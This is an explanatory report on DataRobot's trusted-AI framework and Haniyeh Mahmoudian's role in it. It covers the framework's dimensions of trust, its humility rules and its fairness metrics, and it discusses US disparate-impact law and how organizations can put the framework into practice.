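# Haniyeh Mahmoudian and DataRobot's framework for trusted AI

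## What is DataRobot's trusted-AI framework, and what was Mahmoudian's part in it?

DataRobot is a Boston company that sells software for building, running and monitoring machine-learning models. It specializes in automated machine learning. A customer supplies a table of past cases and names the outcome to predict, and the software trains many kinds of model on the table and ranks them on a leaderboard. A bank might use it to predict which borrowers will repay. DataRobot (2021) reported selling to a third of the Fortune 50 and to US defense and intelligence agencies.

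Trusted AI is DataRobot's name for its approach to making AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. The framework sorts the qualities of these systems into three groups (performance, operations and ethics) and divides these into 13 "dimensions of trust", such as accuracy, security and privacy. DataRobot's guide *Trusted AI 101* describes the framework most fully. It presents the dimensions as guideposts, not a checklist, so there is no score or pass mark. The company meant the advice to work on other vendors' software too, though the guide ends with a tour of DataRobot's own features.

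Haniyeh Mahmoudian, DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist, became the framework's best-known advocate. A team developed the framework, and her colleagues published the earliest statements of it.

### Mahmoudian's career

Mahmoudian trained as an astrophysicist, studying physics at Sharif University of Technology in Iran and then taking her doctorate at the University of Bonn. Before joining DataRobot, she worked for the payments company ACI Worldwide and then for Oracle, where she worked on fairness in machine learning, according to her profile on The Org, a site that publishes company charts. At DataRobot she worked with customers and did research on privacy, bias and trust.

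DataRobot announced Mahmoudian's appointment as Global AI Ethicist on 21 April 2021, though the title had appeared on her slides at least a month earlier, in March. The post was new, and she was to lead a new Applied AI Ethics Team that would give customers technical resources and governance advice. In April 2022 she joined the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President and the White House on artificial intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

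Her departure is harder to date. The Org puts it in September 2024, but its dates may be unreliable, because the same profile lists her as Global AI Ethicist from June 2019, almost two years before DataRobot announced the role. June 2019 is more likely when she joined the company. She still held the role in February 2024, when DataRobot joined a US government consortium on AI safety and quoted her under that title in its press release (DataRobot, 2024).

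### Who wrote the framework

Ted Kwartler, DataRobot's vice president of Trusted AI, led the team behind the framework. In August 2020, the team had more than 40 engineers, data scientists and developers, according to DataRobot (2020). One of its data scientists, Sarah Khatry, had set out the company's position a month earlier in DataRobot's *AI You Can Trust* (2020). Khatry listed faults instead of the three groups: unexplainable models in high-stakes decisions, models with access to information they should not have, training data that lacks diversity, and bias.

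The earliest known dated statement of the three groups is a podcast interview of 30 October 2020, which Metacast's *Jett Oristaglio, DataRobot* (2020) summarizes. Oristaglio, another DataRobot data scientist, said that trust has many dimensions and grouped them under performance, operations and ethics. This suggests the scheme took shape in the second half of 2020, although Khatry may simply have left it out of a short post.

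Oristaglio also wrote an undated article, *The Three Pillars of Trusted AI*. Scott Reed completed the series with *The Second Pillar of Trusted AI*, on operations, and *The Third Pillar of Trusted AI*, on ethics. Together, the articles list 12 items. Oristaglio named data quality, accuracy and speed as the main criteria of performance and mentioned robustness in passing. Khatry made robustness and stability a separate item in a series of company blog posts, DataRobot's *Trusted AI Cornerstones* (2021), bringing the total to 13.

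Mahmoudian's company biography, DataRobot's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, credits her with starting the work that put bias and fairness testing into the product. The technology publication VentureBeat gave her an award for that work in July 2021 (DataRobot, 2021). According to The Org, she also worked on "developing a responsible AI framework", but it doesn't specify which parts were hers. These sources don't establish that she invented the three groups, but she did a good deal to spread them. For instance, Carahsoft, a reseller of software to government, advertised a session on the dimensions of trust with her and Colin Priest, DataRobot's global lead in AI governance.

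### Performance

DataRobot attaches a question to each group. For performance, the question is how well the model can make predictions from data.

Kwartler and Mahmoudian (2021), in *Data Ethics*, used the example of a model that helps decide which small businesses get a government-backed loan. The model uses a business's revenue, industry, number of employees and age to produce a score between 0 and 1, and the lender has to choose a cutoff. The lender will extend too much credit if the cutoff is too low and miss business if it is too high. Any cutoff will separate some very similar businesses. In their slides, two retailers each have revenue of $5 million. One has 22 employees and has traded for 10 months, the other has 24 employees and has traded for 13 months, and only one of them gets the loan.

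The first dimension is *data quality*. The lender should know where its records came from, when it obtained them and how it checked them, and should look for duplicates, outliers and missing values, including disguised ones, before training a model. The most serious problem is target leakage, which means training the model on information it will not have when it makes real predictions. DataRobot's *Data Quality as a Dimension of Trusted AI* gives the example of late fees, which appear in old loan files and predict default very well. New applicants have not yet had a loan on which to incur these fees, so a model that relies on them will do very well in testing but badly in use.

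*Accuracy* covers several measures. The usual one for a yes-or-no model is log loss: the average of −ln(p) over past cases, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower defaults after the model put the chance of repayment at 50%, the loss for that case is 0.69. If the model had put it at 99%, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost far more. A confusion matrix, which counts each kind of right and wrong decision at a given cutoff, adds something that log loss cannot: it separates loans to firms that default from refusals of firms that would have repaid. (A lender will struggle to count the second kind, because a refused firm leaves no repayment history.)

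Khatry distinguished *robustness* from *stability*, though the framework puts them in one dimension. A stable model's score changes only slightly when an input does, say from 22 employees to 23. Robustness concerns large disturbances and values that were absent from the training data. If somebody types revenue of $5 billion by mistake, the score might shoot up, level off or drop to zero, and the lender should find out which before using the model on applicants.

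*Speed* is the time the model takes to produce a prediction. How much it matters depends on the job. For a process that runs once a month and takes an hour, Khatry thought it was rarely worth giving up accuracy to save ten minutes. An online advertising model, however, may have only milliseconds to produce a prediction. Oristaglio gave the example of a self-driving car that could make a decision only once every three seconds.

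### Operations

The loan model can do well on all four dimensions of performance and still fail in use, because, as DataRobot's *The Operations Pillar of Trusted AI* explains, an AI system also includes the people and other software around the model. Operations concerns how reliable that surrounding system is.

Most of the trouble would start in *governance and monitoring*, because the lender trained its model on past data that stops being a good guide. In the second *Trusted AI Cornerstones* post (2021), Khatry named the COVID-19 pandemic as an event that can make a sound model untrustworthy. A model trained on years of steady trade would go on approving loans to restaurants in the spring of 2020.

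Drift is the general name for this kind of change in the incoming data. DataRobot's *Governance and Monitoring as Dimensions of Trusted AI* recommends the population stability index as a measure of it. The lender divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's share of new applications (a) with its share of the training data (e). The index is the sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e). If firms under two years old made up half of the training data and now make up 70% of applicants, the index for that feature is about 0.17; with no change it would be zero. A rising index is a reason to check the model and perhaps retrain it. On the same page, DataRobot advises having a backup for sudden failures, such as a copy of the model on another server, a simpler set of rules, or people doing the work by hand.

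Accountability is not a separate dimension of the framework. It is covered here, through the version histories and prediction logs that let a lender trace a bad decision to its cause. DataRobot gives little advice on who should answer for that decision. It recommends joint oversight by IT specialists, data scientists and business users, which is a sensible division of labor, but a lender could follow that advice fully and still have the three groups blaming each other.

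*Compliance* means being able to satisfy a regulator, and in practice that means documenting how the lender built, deployed and uses the model. Reed pointed out that different readers need different things from those documents. The legal team may want to know where the data came from, while the risk department may want to know how this version differs from the last one, and the business sponsor may want to know what the error rate costs in dollars.

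*Security* protects the applicants' data and the model. Outside certifications, such as for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, count as evidence. Security can conflict with openness. DataRobot's *Security as a Dimension of Trusted AI* warns that even a prediction interval (the range within which the true value probably lies) can help an attacker probe a model on a public interface, though it also helps honest users judge how far to rely on the prediction.

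*Business rules* specify when and how the company should use the model. A lender might use the model to approve or reject small loans and leave large ones to a loan officer.

### Humility rules

The remaining dimension of operations is *humility*, by which DataRobot means a system's ability to recognize an uncertain prediction and respond by a rule set in advance. A humility rule applies to a single application, whereas drift occurs across many applications over weeks or months. DataRobot released the feature as Humble AI in mid-2020, before the earliest dated statement of the three groups.

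Each rule, as DataRobot explained at the launch, pairs a trigger with an action. The person who owns the deployed model writes the rules, up to ten of them. DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, the current documentation, offers three main triggers:

- Uncertain prediction. For a yes-or-no model this fires when the score falls between two bounds. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender might choose 0.45 and 0.55.
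- Outlying input. This fires when a number, such as revenue, lies outside a set range.
- Low observation region. This fires when a category is missing from an approved list, such as an industry to which the lender has never lent.

An application arrives from a retailer, and the model scores it at 0.52. The software checks the score and the inputs against every rule, and the first trigger fires. The result depends on the rule's action. "No operation" logs the event and leaves the prediction unchanged, an override replaces the prediction with a value the owner chose beforehand, and the third action returns an error. Khatry also described alerts that call in a human operator, but the documentation does not list an alert among the actions, so a lender that wants human review would presumably have to route flagged cases to a loan officer itself.

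When several rules are triggered at once, the software returns an error if any of them returns one. Otherwise, it applies the first rule on the list that changes the prediction. In DataRobot's example, a model predicts 100, one rule would change that to 55, and the next would change it to 66, so the result is 55. If the second rule returned an error instead, the result would be an error.

How much protection this gives depends heavily on the settings. Both rules that DataRobot recommends by default take no action, so a customer who accepts them only gets a log. That is a reasonable way to start because, as DataRobot noted elsewhere, it shows whether a trigger fires too often or too rarely, but it doesn't help the retailer at 0.52.

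An override replaces an uncertain prediction with a "safe" value. In Reed's example, it labels a blurry photograph that could be a dog or a wolf as "dog" and marks it for later review. It is less obvious what "safe" means in lending, where refusing a borderline applicant protects the lender but denies the applicant a loan.

The triggers can also miss strange combinations of inputs, because they check only where the score falls and each feature separately. An application with ordinary values and a score of 0.97 will pass every check, even if those values rarely occur together and the model is quite wrong.

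### Ethics

For ethics, DataRobot asks how well the model aligns with "my values" and what its real impact on the world is. The loan model could have clean data, low error and perfect monitoring and still do harm. For example, it might turn down young firms, most of which belong to recent immigrants in this lender's town. Oristaglio considered ethics the most overlooked of the three groups and also the most important, because accuracy is worth nothing if the model's effect is harmful.

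*Privacy* begins with working out which data could identify a person and then protecting it. *Bias and fairness* concerns whether the model treats groups of people differently. The lender can test this by comparing how often each group gets the loan (representation) or how often the model is wrong about each group (error). *Explainability* methods such as SHAP estimate how much each input raised or lowered an individual score, so a refused retailer could learn that its ten months of trading counted against it. *Transparency*, which is linked to explainability, is how much of the model's workings the lender reveals. *Impact* covers the effect on everyone concerned, including applicants, and the main tool is an impact assessment, a structured review that starts before modeling.

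The word "my" matters in this group of questions. Reed's version refers to the organization's ethics and values, and DataRobot's *Impact as a Dimension of Trusted AI* explains that no agreed ethical standard is detailed enough to guide the design of an AI system, and that there will probably never be one. Beyond what the law requires, each company must make its own judgments. This position is honest and makes the framework usable in many industries, but it also means that a lender who cares only about default rates could answer the first question with a clear conscience. The main safeguard against that is the second question, about impact, which depends on the lender inviting the right people to the assessment and listening to them.

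Reed closed the series by claiming that full trust allows no trade-offs between the pillars. That seems too strong, and his colleagues' material contradicts it. Oristaglio warned that tuning a model purely for accuracy can make it slower and harder to explain. DataRobot's platform includes a chart that plots bias against accuracy so that the customer can pick a compromise. Reed himself had asked, a few paragraphs earlier, whether to give up some performance for a model that people can explain. It would be more defensible to say that a lender should not ignore any of the three groups, though it will often have to give up something in one to gain in another.

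### Trust or reliance?

DataRobot regards trust as part of the relationship between a person and a system, rather than a quality of the system like accuracy, so no vendor can supply it with the product. The highest bar in DataRobot's guide is a system to which a person would entrust their own life, and the company asks readers what they would need before doing so.

Because the relationship differs from person to person, each person needs different evidence. DataRobot calls this evidence "trust signals", meaning the metrics, charts, certificates and other indicators by which someone can judge a system on a given dimension. The guide compares them to the diploma on a doctor's wall or the punctuality of a business partner. For the loan model, a risk manager might want the confusion matrix and the drift chart, and an examiner from the banking regulator would want the compliance file. The applicant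 has little use for these and wants to know the reasons for the decision and how to contest it. Most of the signals the guide lists among the platform's features serve the risk manager and the examiner, and an applicant will see one only if the lender chooses to share it.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of "trust" in AI at all. Mark Ryan, then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, but his objection applies at least as strongly to DataRobot's talk of a trusting relationship with a machine.

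In Ryan's analysis, if I trust you to do something, I am confident that you will do it, I believe you are competent, and I am vulnerable if you let me down. All three can be true of a lender and its loan model. That is enough for the "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction about behavior, but Ryan replied that this describes reliance. He borrowed a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, and he can disappoint them, but he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him. On the "affective" account, trust also requires goodwill, meaning that the trusted person is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the "normative" account, it requires a commitment that the trusted person can be blamed for breaking. A model has no goodwill and cannot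 be blamed, so it cannot be trusted on either account.

Ryan considered several replies. Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested that people can have a "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to them something like another person. Ryan agreed but called this quasi-trust misplaced. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani had argued that people trust whole networks of humans and machines, such as an eBay auction. Ryan answered that users trust the company and rely on its algorithms. The same distinction applies to a bank and its loan model.

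He also had a practical worry that, if people regard the machine as the trusted party, its makers could blame it, as when a carmaker denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. He therefore wanted to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep the word "trustworthy" for organizations and the people in them.

Someone who uses "trust" loosely can dismiss the point about definitions, but the point about blame is harder to answer, especially because this framework is vague about accountability.

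Most of the framework still holds if "trust" means justified reliance. The parts on performance and operations need little rewriting, and trust signals become evidence that reliance is justified. The claim about relationships holds in a weaker form, because whether reliance is justified depends on who is relying on the system, for what, and with what evidence. This reading is arguably better for a lender. Ryan observed that people sometimes trust in spite of a bad record, as when they sign a peace treaty with an old enemy, but a lender should not trust a loan model in spite of its record.

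The guide's comparisons of AI to people are weaker. It likens AI systems to business advisors and to friends with good taste in television, and describes making one "a valued member of your team". DataRobot's *Business Rules in Trusted AI* calls AI "just another tool", which is closer to Ryan's view and probably to how a bank should think about AI.

The ethics group fits least well because, although explainability helps a lender decide whether its reliance is justified, fairness, privacy and impact mostly protect the applicant, who is subject to the model but doesn't rely on it. A lender could have very good reasons to rely on a model that treats applicants unfairly. The reason to fix such a model is that the lender owes its applicants fair treatment, and on Ryan's view the lender is also the only party here that applicants could trust.

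## How does the framework test whether a model is fair?

DataRobot's fairness tests compare a model's results across groups of people, such as men and women. One of the eight metrics, statistical parity, checks whether each group gets the good outcome at the same rate. VentureBeat (2021) credits Mahmoudian with writing the platform's code for this metric and the plain-language explanations of the results. DataRobot released the full set of tests on 15 December, apparently in 2020, according to TechTarget.

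Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that non-technical people need language they understand, but that just telling them their model is biased doesn't solve anything. So the explanations also direct the user to the data behind the result.

Mahmoudian thought the right metric depends on the use. An employer would probably want a diverse workforce, so it should look at whether the model selects each group equally often. In health care, she cared less about representation than about whether the model wrongly denies patients access.

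### Representation and error

Her two cases match the platform's two kinds of metric, *fairness by representation* and *fairness by error*. Representation metrics compare how often each group gets the favorable outcome, which is the decision that the person affected would prefer. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference* recommends them when a company controls the outcome or is willing to depart from the historical record. It recommends error metrics when the company wants to match that record equally well for everyone.

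The metrics are easiest to define with four counts for each group. TP is the number of people the model correctly gave the favorable outcome, and FP is the number it wrongly gave that outcome. TN is the number it correctly denied the outcome, and FN is the number it wrongly denied it.

| Metric | Score for each group |
| --- | --- |
| Proportional parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group |
| Equal parity | TP + FP |
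| Favorable class balance | average model score among people whose actual outcome was favorable |
| Unfavorable class balance | average model score among people whose actual outcome was unfavorable |
| True favorable rate parity | TP / (TP + FN) |
| True unfavorable rate parity | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Favorable predictive value parity | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Unfavorable predictive value parity | TN / (TN + FN) |

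Proportional parity is DataRobot's name for statistical parity, the metric that Mahmoudian coded. Equal parity compares numbers of people, so it suits a rule requiring equal numbers of men and women on a corporate board. DataRobot describes the two class-balance metrics as measures of representation, but they compare people who had the same actual outcome, so they are closer to the error metrics.

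The platform divides each group's score by the highest group's score to get a fairness value between 0 and 1. It marks a group in red if its value is below a threshold, which is 0.8 unless the customer changes it.

In DataRobot's main example, 70 men and 30 women apply for a job, and the model selects 60 of the men and 5 of the women. The selection rates are 85.7% and 16.7%, so the women's fairness value, which is their rate divided by the men's, is about 0.19, far below the passing threshold of 0.8. The model would have to select at least 21 women to pass.

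For the four metrics at the bottom of the table, the documentation uses different counts. It works through each metric separately, but the counts fit together as one model. Of the 70 men, the model correctly selects 50, wrongly selects 5, correctly refuses 5 and wrongly refuses 10. For the 30 women, the numbers are 8, 2, 8 and 12. Running five of the metrics on this one model gives very different results:

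| Metric | Men | Women | Lower score ÷ higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional parity | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| True favorable rate | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| True unfavorable rate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Favorable predictive value | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unfavorable predictive value | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The model fails the first three tests and passes the last two, so a customer who chose predictive value would see no red. The true unfavorable rate is also easy to misread, because the men score below the threshold even though the errors behind that score helped them. The model selected half of the men whom the company had not hired.

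DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness as Dimensions of Trusted AI* uses "predictive parity" to mean that the model is right equally often for each group. Researchers normally use the term for equal precision, which the platform calls "favorable predictive value parity". This model predicts correctly for 79% of the men and 53% of the women, a ratio of 0.68, so it fails the guide's version of predictive parity but passes the usual one.

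### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment regulation. DataRobot's reference gives the example of an employer that interviews 80% of men and 40% of women, which it says "violates this law".

That is an overstatement. The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), the agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it,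 which means providing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance.

The Guidelines don't apply to age or disability discrimination, and the four-fifths rule covers only selection rates. But DataRobot's default applies to any protected feature and any of the metrics. A lender that finds a ratio of 0.82 between two groups' error rates therefore passes DataRobot's test, though no regulator set that test.

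The rule may not last much longer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims, which allege that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow for liability regardless of an employer's likely intent and so push employers toward decisions based on race. The opinion acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect.

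The EEOC planned to rescind the disparate impact guidance in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal had gone to the White House for review by the time Law360 published *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Rescission would not abolish disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel wants to make the employer's part very easy to prove and the plaintiff's two parts hard. The National Law Review pointed out that private plaintiffs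 and state agencies can still bring cases. Some states and cities also require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers still have good reason to calculate the ratio, though they should not assume that reaching 0.8 makes them legally safe.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. None of the eight metrics tests this. In DataRobot's example, the model predicts whether the company hired someone, so a prediction counts as correct if it matches the hiring managers' decision. If the managers were prejudiced, a model could reproduce their decisions and still get excellent scores for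 fairness by error.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfect model selects exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors, so it passes every test based on error rates. But it selects women at half the rate of men, so it fails proportional parity.

To reach 0.8, the employer could select 48 women, 18 of them unqualified, or it could keep the 30 qualified women and select no more than 37 men, turning away 23 who are qualified. Better data or a better algorithm won't help, because the model is already perfect. The conflict comes from the difference in base rates, the share of each group that is qualified.

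The error metrics also conflict with one another when a model makes mistakes, as real models do. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The first is calibration within each group, which means that of the people who get a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to be qualified, whether they are men or women. The second is that qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people should too. The second and third conditions are DataRobot's favorable and unfavorable class balance, so a customer who insists on both will usually have to give up calibration.

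Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Her argument rests on an identity that holds for each group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR is the share of unqualified people the model selects, FNR is the share of qualified people it rejects, and PPV is the favorable predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ, unless the model selects no unqualified people or no qualified people.

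In the job example, suppose the model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. It then selects 60 men, 12 of them unqualified, and 30 women, 6 of them unqualified. Since there are 40 unqualified men and 70 unqualified women in total, the model selects 30% of the unqualified men and about 9% of the unqualified women. An unqualified man is therefore more than three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman.

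A threshold of 0.8 doesn't require exact equality. The true unfavorable rates here are 70% and 91%, a ratio of 0.77, so the model narrowly fails. If 50 women were qualified instead of 30, and the other two rates stayed at 80%, the ratio would be 0.88 and the model would pass all the tests in that example. The conflict is therefore most serious when the groups' base rates are far apart, and people are also most likely to disagree about what fairness requires in those cases.

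DataRobot deals with the conflict by having the customer pick a primary metric from five options, which combine the eight metrics. Customers who are unsure can click "Help me choose", and the software recommends a metric after a series of questions, each based on the previous answer. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness* tells customers to treat the recommendation as a guide, since the questions can't cover every detail of a case and another metric may be equally appropriate.

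This response is sensible and follows Mahmoudian's reasoning about hiring and health care. It makes the choice of metric explicit, but the rejected metrics still matter. An employer that chooses proportional parity for the sake of diversity may still owe an explanation to a qualified man it turned away. The platform also lets customers set the metric after building their models, so a company could look at the results and choose whichever test its model passes. Choosing beforehand and writing down the reason would be better.

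### Finding the source of bias

Once a group falls below the threshold, the next step is to find out why. In a walkthrough for DataRobot (2021), its product manager Natalie Bucklin used a hiring model that treated applicants under 40 differently from those aged 40 and over. The platform's Cross-Class Data Disparity chart plots each feature by its importance to the model and how much it differs between the two groups. Features that are high on both are the most likely causes. In her example, the likely cause was the number of internships. The older applicants mostly had two or fewer, and the younger ones had more.

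Bucklin called this only a possible reason. The chart shows that internships differ by age and that the model relies on them, but not whether they help anyone do the job. The employer can drop the feature if they don't help, but the decision is harder if they do.

Dropping age would not have solved the problem, because internships are a *proxy* for age, meaning that they carry information about it. One way to look for proxies is to train a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other inputs. If this model does no better than chance, those inputs probably reveal little about the characteristic. If it does well, its most important features are the likely proxies, and any that also matter to the hiring model deserve attention first. This method can catch combinations that a chart of single features would miss, such as a postcode and a college that together reveal someone's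 ethnicity. It doesn't determine which proxies to remove, since a feature can reveal someone's sex and also be a legitimate requirement of the job.

Bias can also appear after launch. In Bucklin's example, a deployed model was fair at first but fell below the fairness threshold for women within a few weeks, while applicants' level of education drifted from the training data. Metrics based on error rates and predictive values are hard to use at this stage. DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* requires an identifier that matches each prediction to its actual outcome, which an employer or lender won't know for the applicants it rejected.

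The alert settings also need checking. By default, a deployment becomes "At Risk" when more than one protected feature is below the threshold. Read literally, this rule would not flag a model that is biased only by gender.

### Mitigation

According to DataRobot's guide, a company can reduce bias before, during or after training. The platform offers automated techniques for doing so before and after training.

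*Reweighing* happens before training. The software weights each row of the training data so that group and outcome are no longer linked. In the standard version, the weight is the expected number of rows with that group and outcome if there were no link, divided by the actual number. Suppose the company's records show that it hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, or 45% overall. Without a link, it would have hired 45 of each, so each hired woman gets a weight of 45/30 = 1.5 and each hired man gets 45/60 = 0.75. The model then learns from data in which both groups have a weighted hiring rate of 45%.

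Mitigation during training usually adds a penalty for unfairness to the error that training minimizes. A larger penalty makes the model more equal but less accurate.

*Rejection option-based classification* is applied after training and changes decisions close to the cutoff, where the model is least certain. In the usual version, people in this range get the favorable outcome if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable one if they don't. For example, if women are the disadvantaged group and the cutoff is 0.5, a woman with a score of 0.48 might be selected and a man with 0.52 rejected.

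That is legally dangerous for a US employer. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to alter employment test results on the basis of race or sex, and a model that scores applicants may well count as a test. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Reweighing is probably less risky, because the finished model can still treat identical applications identically, but its purpose could attract the same objection. The office's opinion also rejects workforce diversity as a business necessity, so Mahmoudian's reason for using proportional parity in hiring has lost official support.

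The platform applies the chosen mitigation technique to the three most accurate eligible models, and the customer can then compare the mitigated models with the originals on the chart of bias against accuracy. DataRobot expects mitigation to reduce accuracy slightly, although in the documentation's own example the mitigated model is both more accurate and less biased. If the historical decisions used to measure accuracy were biased, some of the lost accuracy is only a failure to reproduce those decisions.

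Mitigation works on one protected feature at a time, and the software can't mitigate a model twice, so a company can't correct a model for gender and then for race. Mitigation is also unavailable in projects run with support for SHAP, the method for explaining individual scores, so a lender may have to choose between mitigation and SHAP, although both belong to the framework's ethics group.

### How much of this can software do?

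In *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2024), Hilde Weerts, Florian Pfisterer, Matthias Feurer and colleagues examined fairness in automated machine learning, DataRobot's specialty. They concluded that fairness can't be automated, because harm can enter at many stages, including the choice of what to predict, and treating fairness purely as a quantity to optimize can have bad side effects. But they thought automated tools could still help practitioners, and they called for more systems that assist people with the difficult decisions.

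By that standard, the questionnaire and the disparity chart are the better parts of DataRobot's approach, because they give a person something to think about. Automatic mitigation is weaker because it can raise the fairness value of a model that predicts the wrong thing, and the customer may take the improved number as proof that the problem is solved.

*Risky Analysis* (2023), a report by the US research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from around the world and found that more than a third mentioned, recommended or included at least one faulty technique. One of its main examples was the four-fifths rule, which toolmakers had turned into code and applied in settings it was not designed for. DataRobot's universal 0.8 default is open to the same criticism. The events of 2026 strengthen that criticism, because the default could remain in use after the Guidelines that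 gave the number its meaning are no longer in force.

The tests are also limited to binary classification, so a lender can test whether it approves men and women equally often, but not whether it charges them the same interest rate. Protected features must be categorical, so age has to be divided into bands, and the choice of bands can hide a problem. A model that disadvantages applicants over 60 might pass if the lender puts them in one group with everyone over 40. DataRobot's monitoring documentation still listed both restrictions in May 2026.

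## How did Mahmoudian say organizations should put it into practice?

In a 2021 interview with VentureBeat, Mahmoudian advised businesses to understand their own process, have a framework in place and pick the dimensions relevant to their work. She did not expect every company to work through all 13. An online advertiser might concentrate on speed and privacy, while a hospital would care more about accuracy and explainability. The danger is that a company will dismiss the dimensions where it performs worst as irrelevant.

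She also objected to treating ethics as another word for bias. She said ethics is about the whole process, and that a model can harm the customers who use it just by performing badly. That is a good point, but it fits awkwardly with a framework that puts performance and ethics in separate groups. In a later podcast, Sama's *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D* (2023), she described ethics as a sub-category of trust, which is closer to the published framework.

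Mahmoudian said organizations should start by teaching people about data and AI. Government Transformation's *What does it take to trust AI?*, an article by a DataRobot data scientist, quotes her as saying that "the first component is people." She, Kwartler, Khatry and Adel Nehme set out a procedure for applying the framework in the white paper *Data Literacy for Responsible AI* (2021). Lawyers, IT staff and managers have to approve a model under this procedure, and their approval means little if they can't read a confusion matrix. In DataRobot's *How to Build & Govern Trusted AI Systems* (2021), Kwartler recommended assessing how well an organization handles data and then educating the people involved until they share a common understanding.

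The procedure has seven steps: classify the decision, identify the stakeholders, assess the impact, rate the hazards, test the model, get sign-offs and monitor the model in use. Suppose, for example, that an employer gets 20,000 applications a year and wants a model to choose which résumés a recruiter will read.

### Classifying the decision

DataRobot's AI Risk Framework sorts decisions into three levels by the size of the possible loss:

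- Lowest: losses under $100,000.
- Middle: losses of $100,000 to $1 million, or injury to someone's livelihood.
- Highest: losses above $1 million, or death.

In DataRobot's *How to Build and Govern Trusted AI Systems*, Reed explained that classifying a decision helps a company determine what the model should do and what a person should do. The greater the risk, the more the company should do to mitigate it, and people should be able to override the model if necessary. On that principle, a model that picks subject lines for marketing emails could probably run unattended, while a doctor should treat a model's cancer diagnosis as advice.

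In DataRobot's *An Introduction to AI Impact Statements* (2021), Priest suggested a quick way for a company to start. It lists every model it has proposed or already uses, scores each one's risk with a short questionnaire, and then assesses a single high-risk model in detail. He thought an app that recommends music needs much less scrutiny than one for recruitment or medical diagnosis.

It is less clear that recruitment would count as serious under the money thresholds. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, each of whom would have had a 1 in 50 chance of a job worth $10,000 more to them than their next-best option. Each applicant loses $200 on average, far below $100,000. Together they lose $200,000 a year, enough for the middle level, and $1 million over five years. The same filter could therefore go in any of the three levels, depending on whether the employer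 counts losses per applicant, per year or over the filter's whole life.

The employer might also count only its own losses, which could be small because it still fills its vacancies. Even among applicants, the gains of those hired may roughly offset the losses of those rejected. But that doesn't make the harm acceptable if the people rejected are mostly women returning from maternity leave.

The clause about livelihood helps because it needs no arithmetic. An employer who reads it broadly will put any hiring model in at least the middle level. One who reads it narrowly could argue that a refused interview doesn't injure anyone's livelihood, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. That argument is plausible for one employer, but much less so if dozens buy the same filter. It would be safer to add up the losses of everyone the model affects over its expected life, and to treat a large number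 of affected people as a reason for scrutiny in itself.

### Stakeholders and the impact assessment

Kwartler divided the people involved with a model into four roles. "Innovators" are the business leaders who identify the problem, "creators" are the data scientists, and "implementers" are the IT staff who keep the model running. "Consumers" are those who receive its output, and he included both the company's compliance team and the person the decision is about. Grouping these two is odd, because a compliance officer can stop the résumé filter while an applicant may not know it exists.

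DataRobot's advice on impact assessments is better on this point. DataRobot counts the employees, customers or patients whom a model affects as stakeholders, and recommends involving representatives of every stakeholder. This is hard to do for a résumé filter because applicants have no organization to represent them. Recent hires are easy to find, but the old process favored them. A trade union or a disability group might be more useful.

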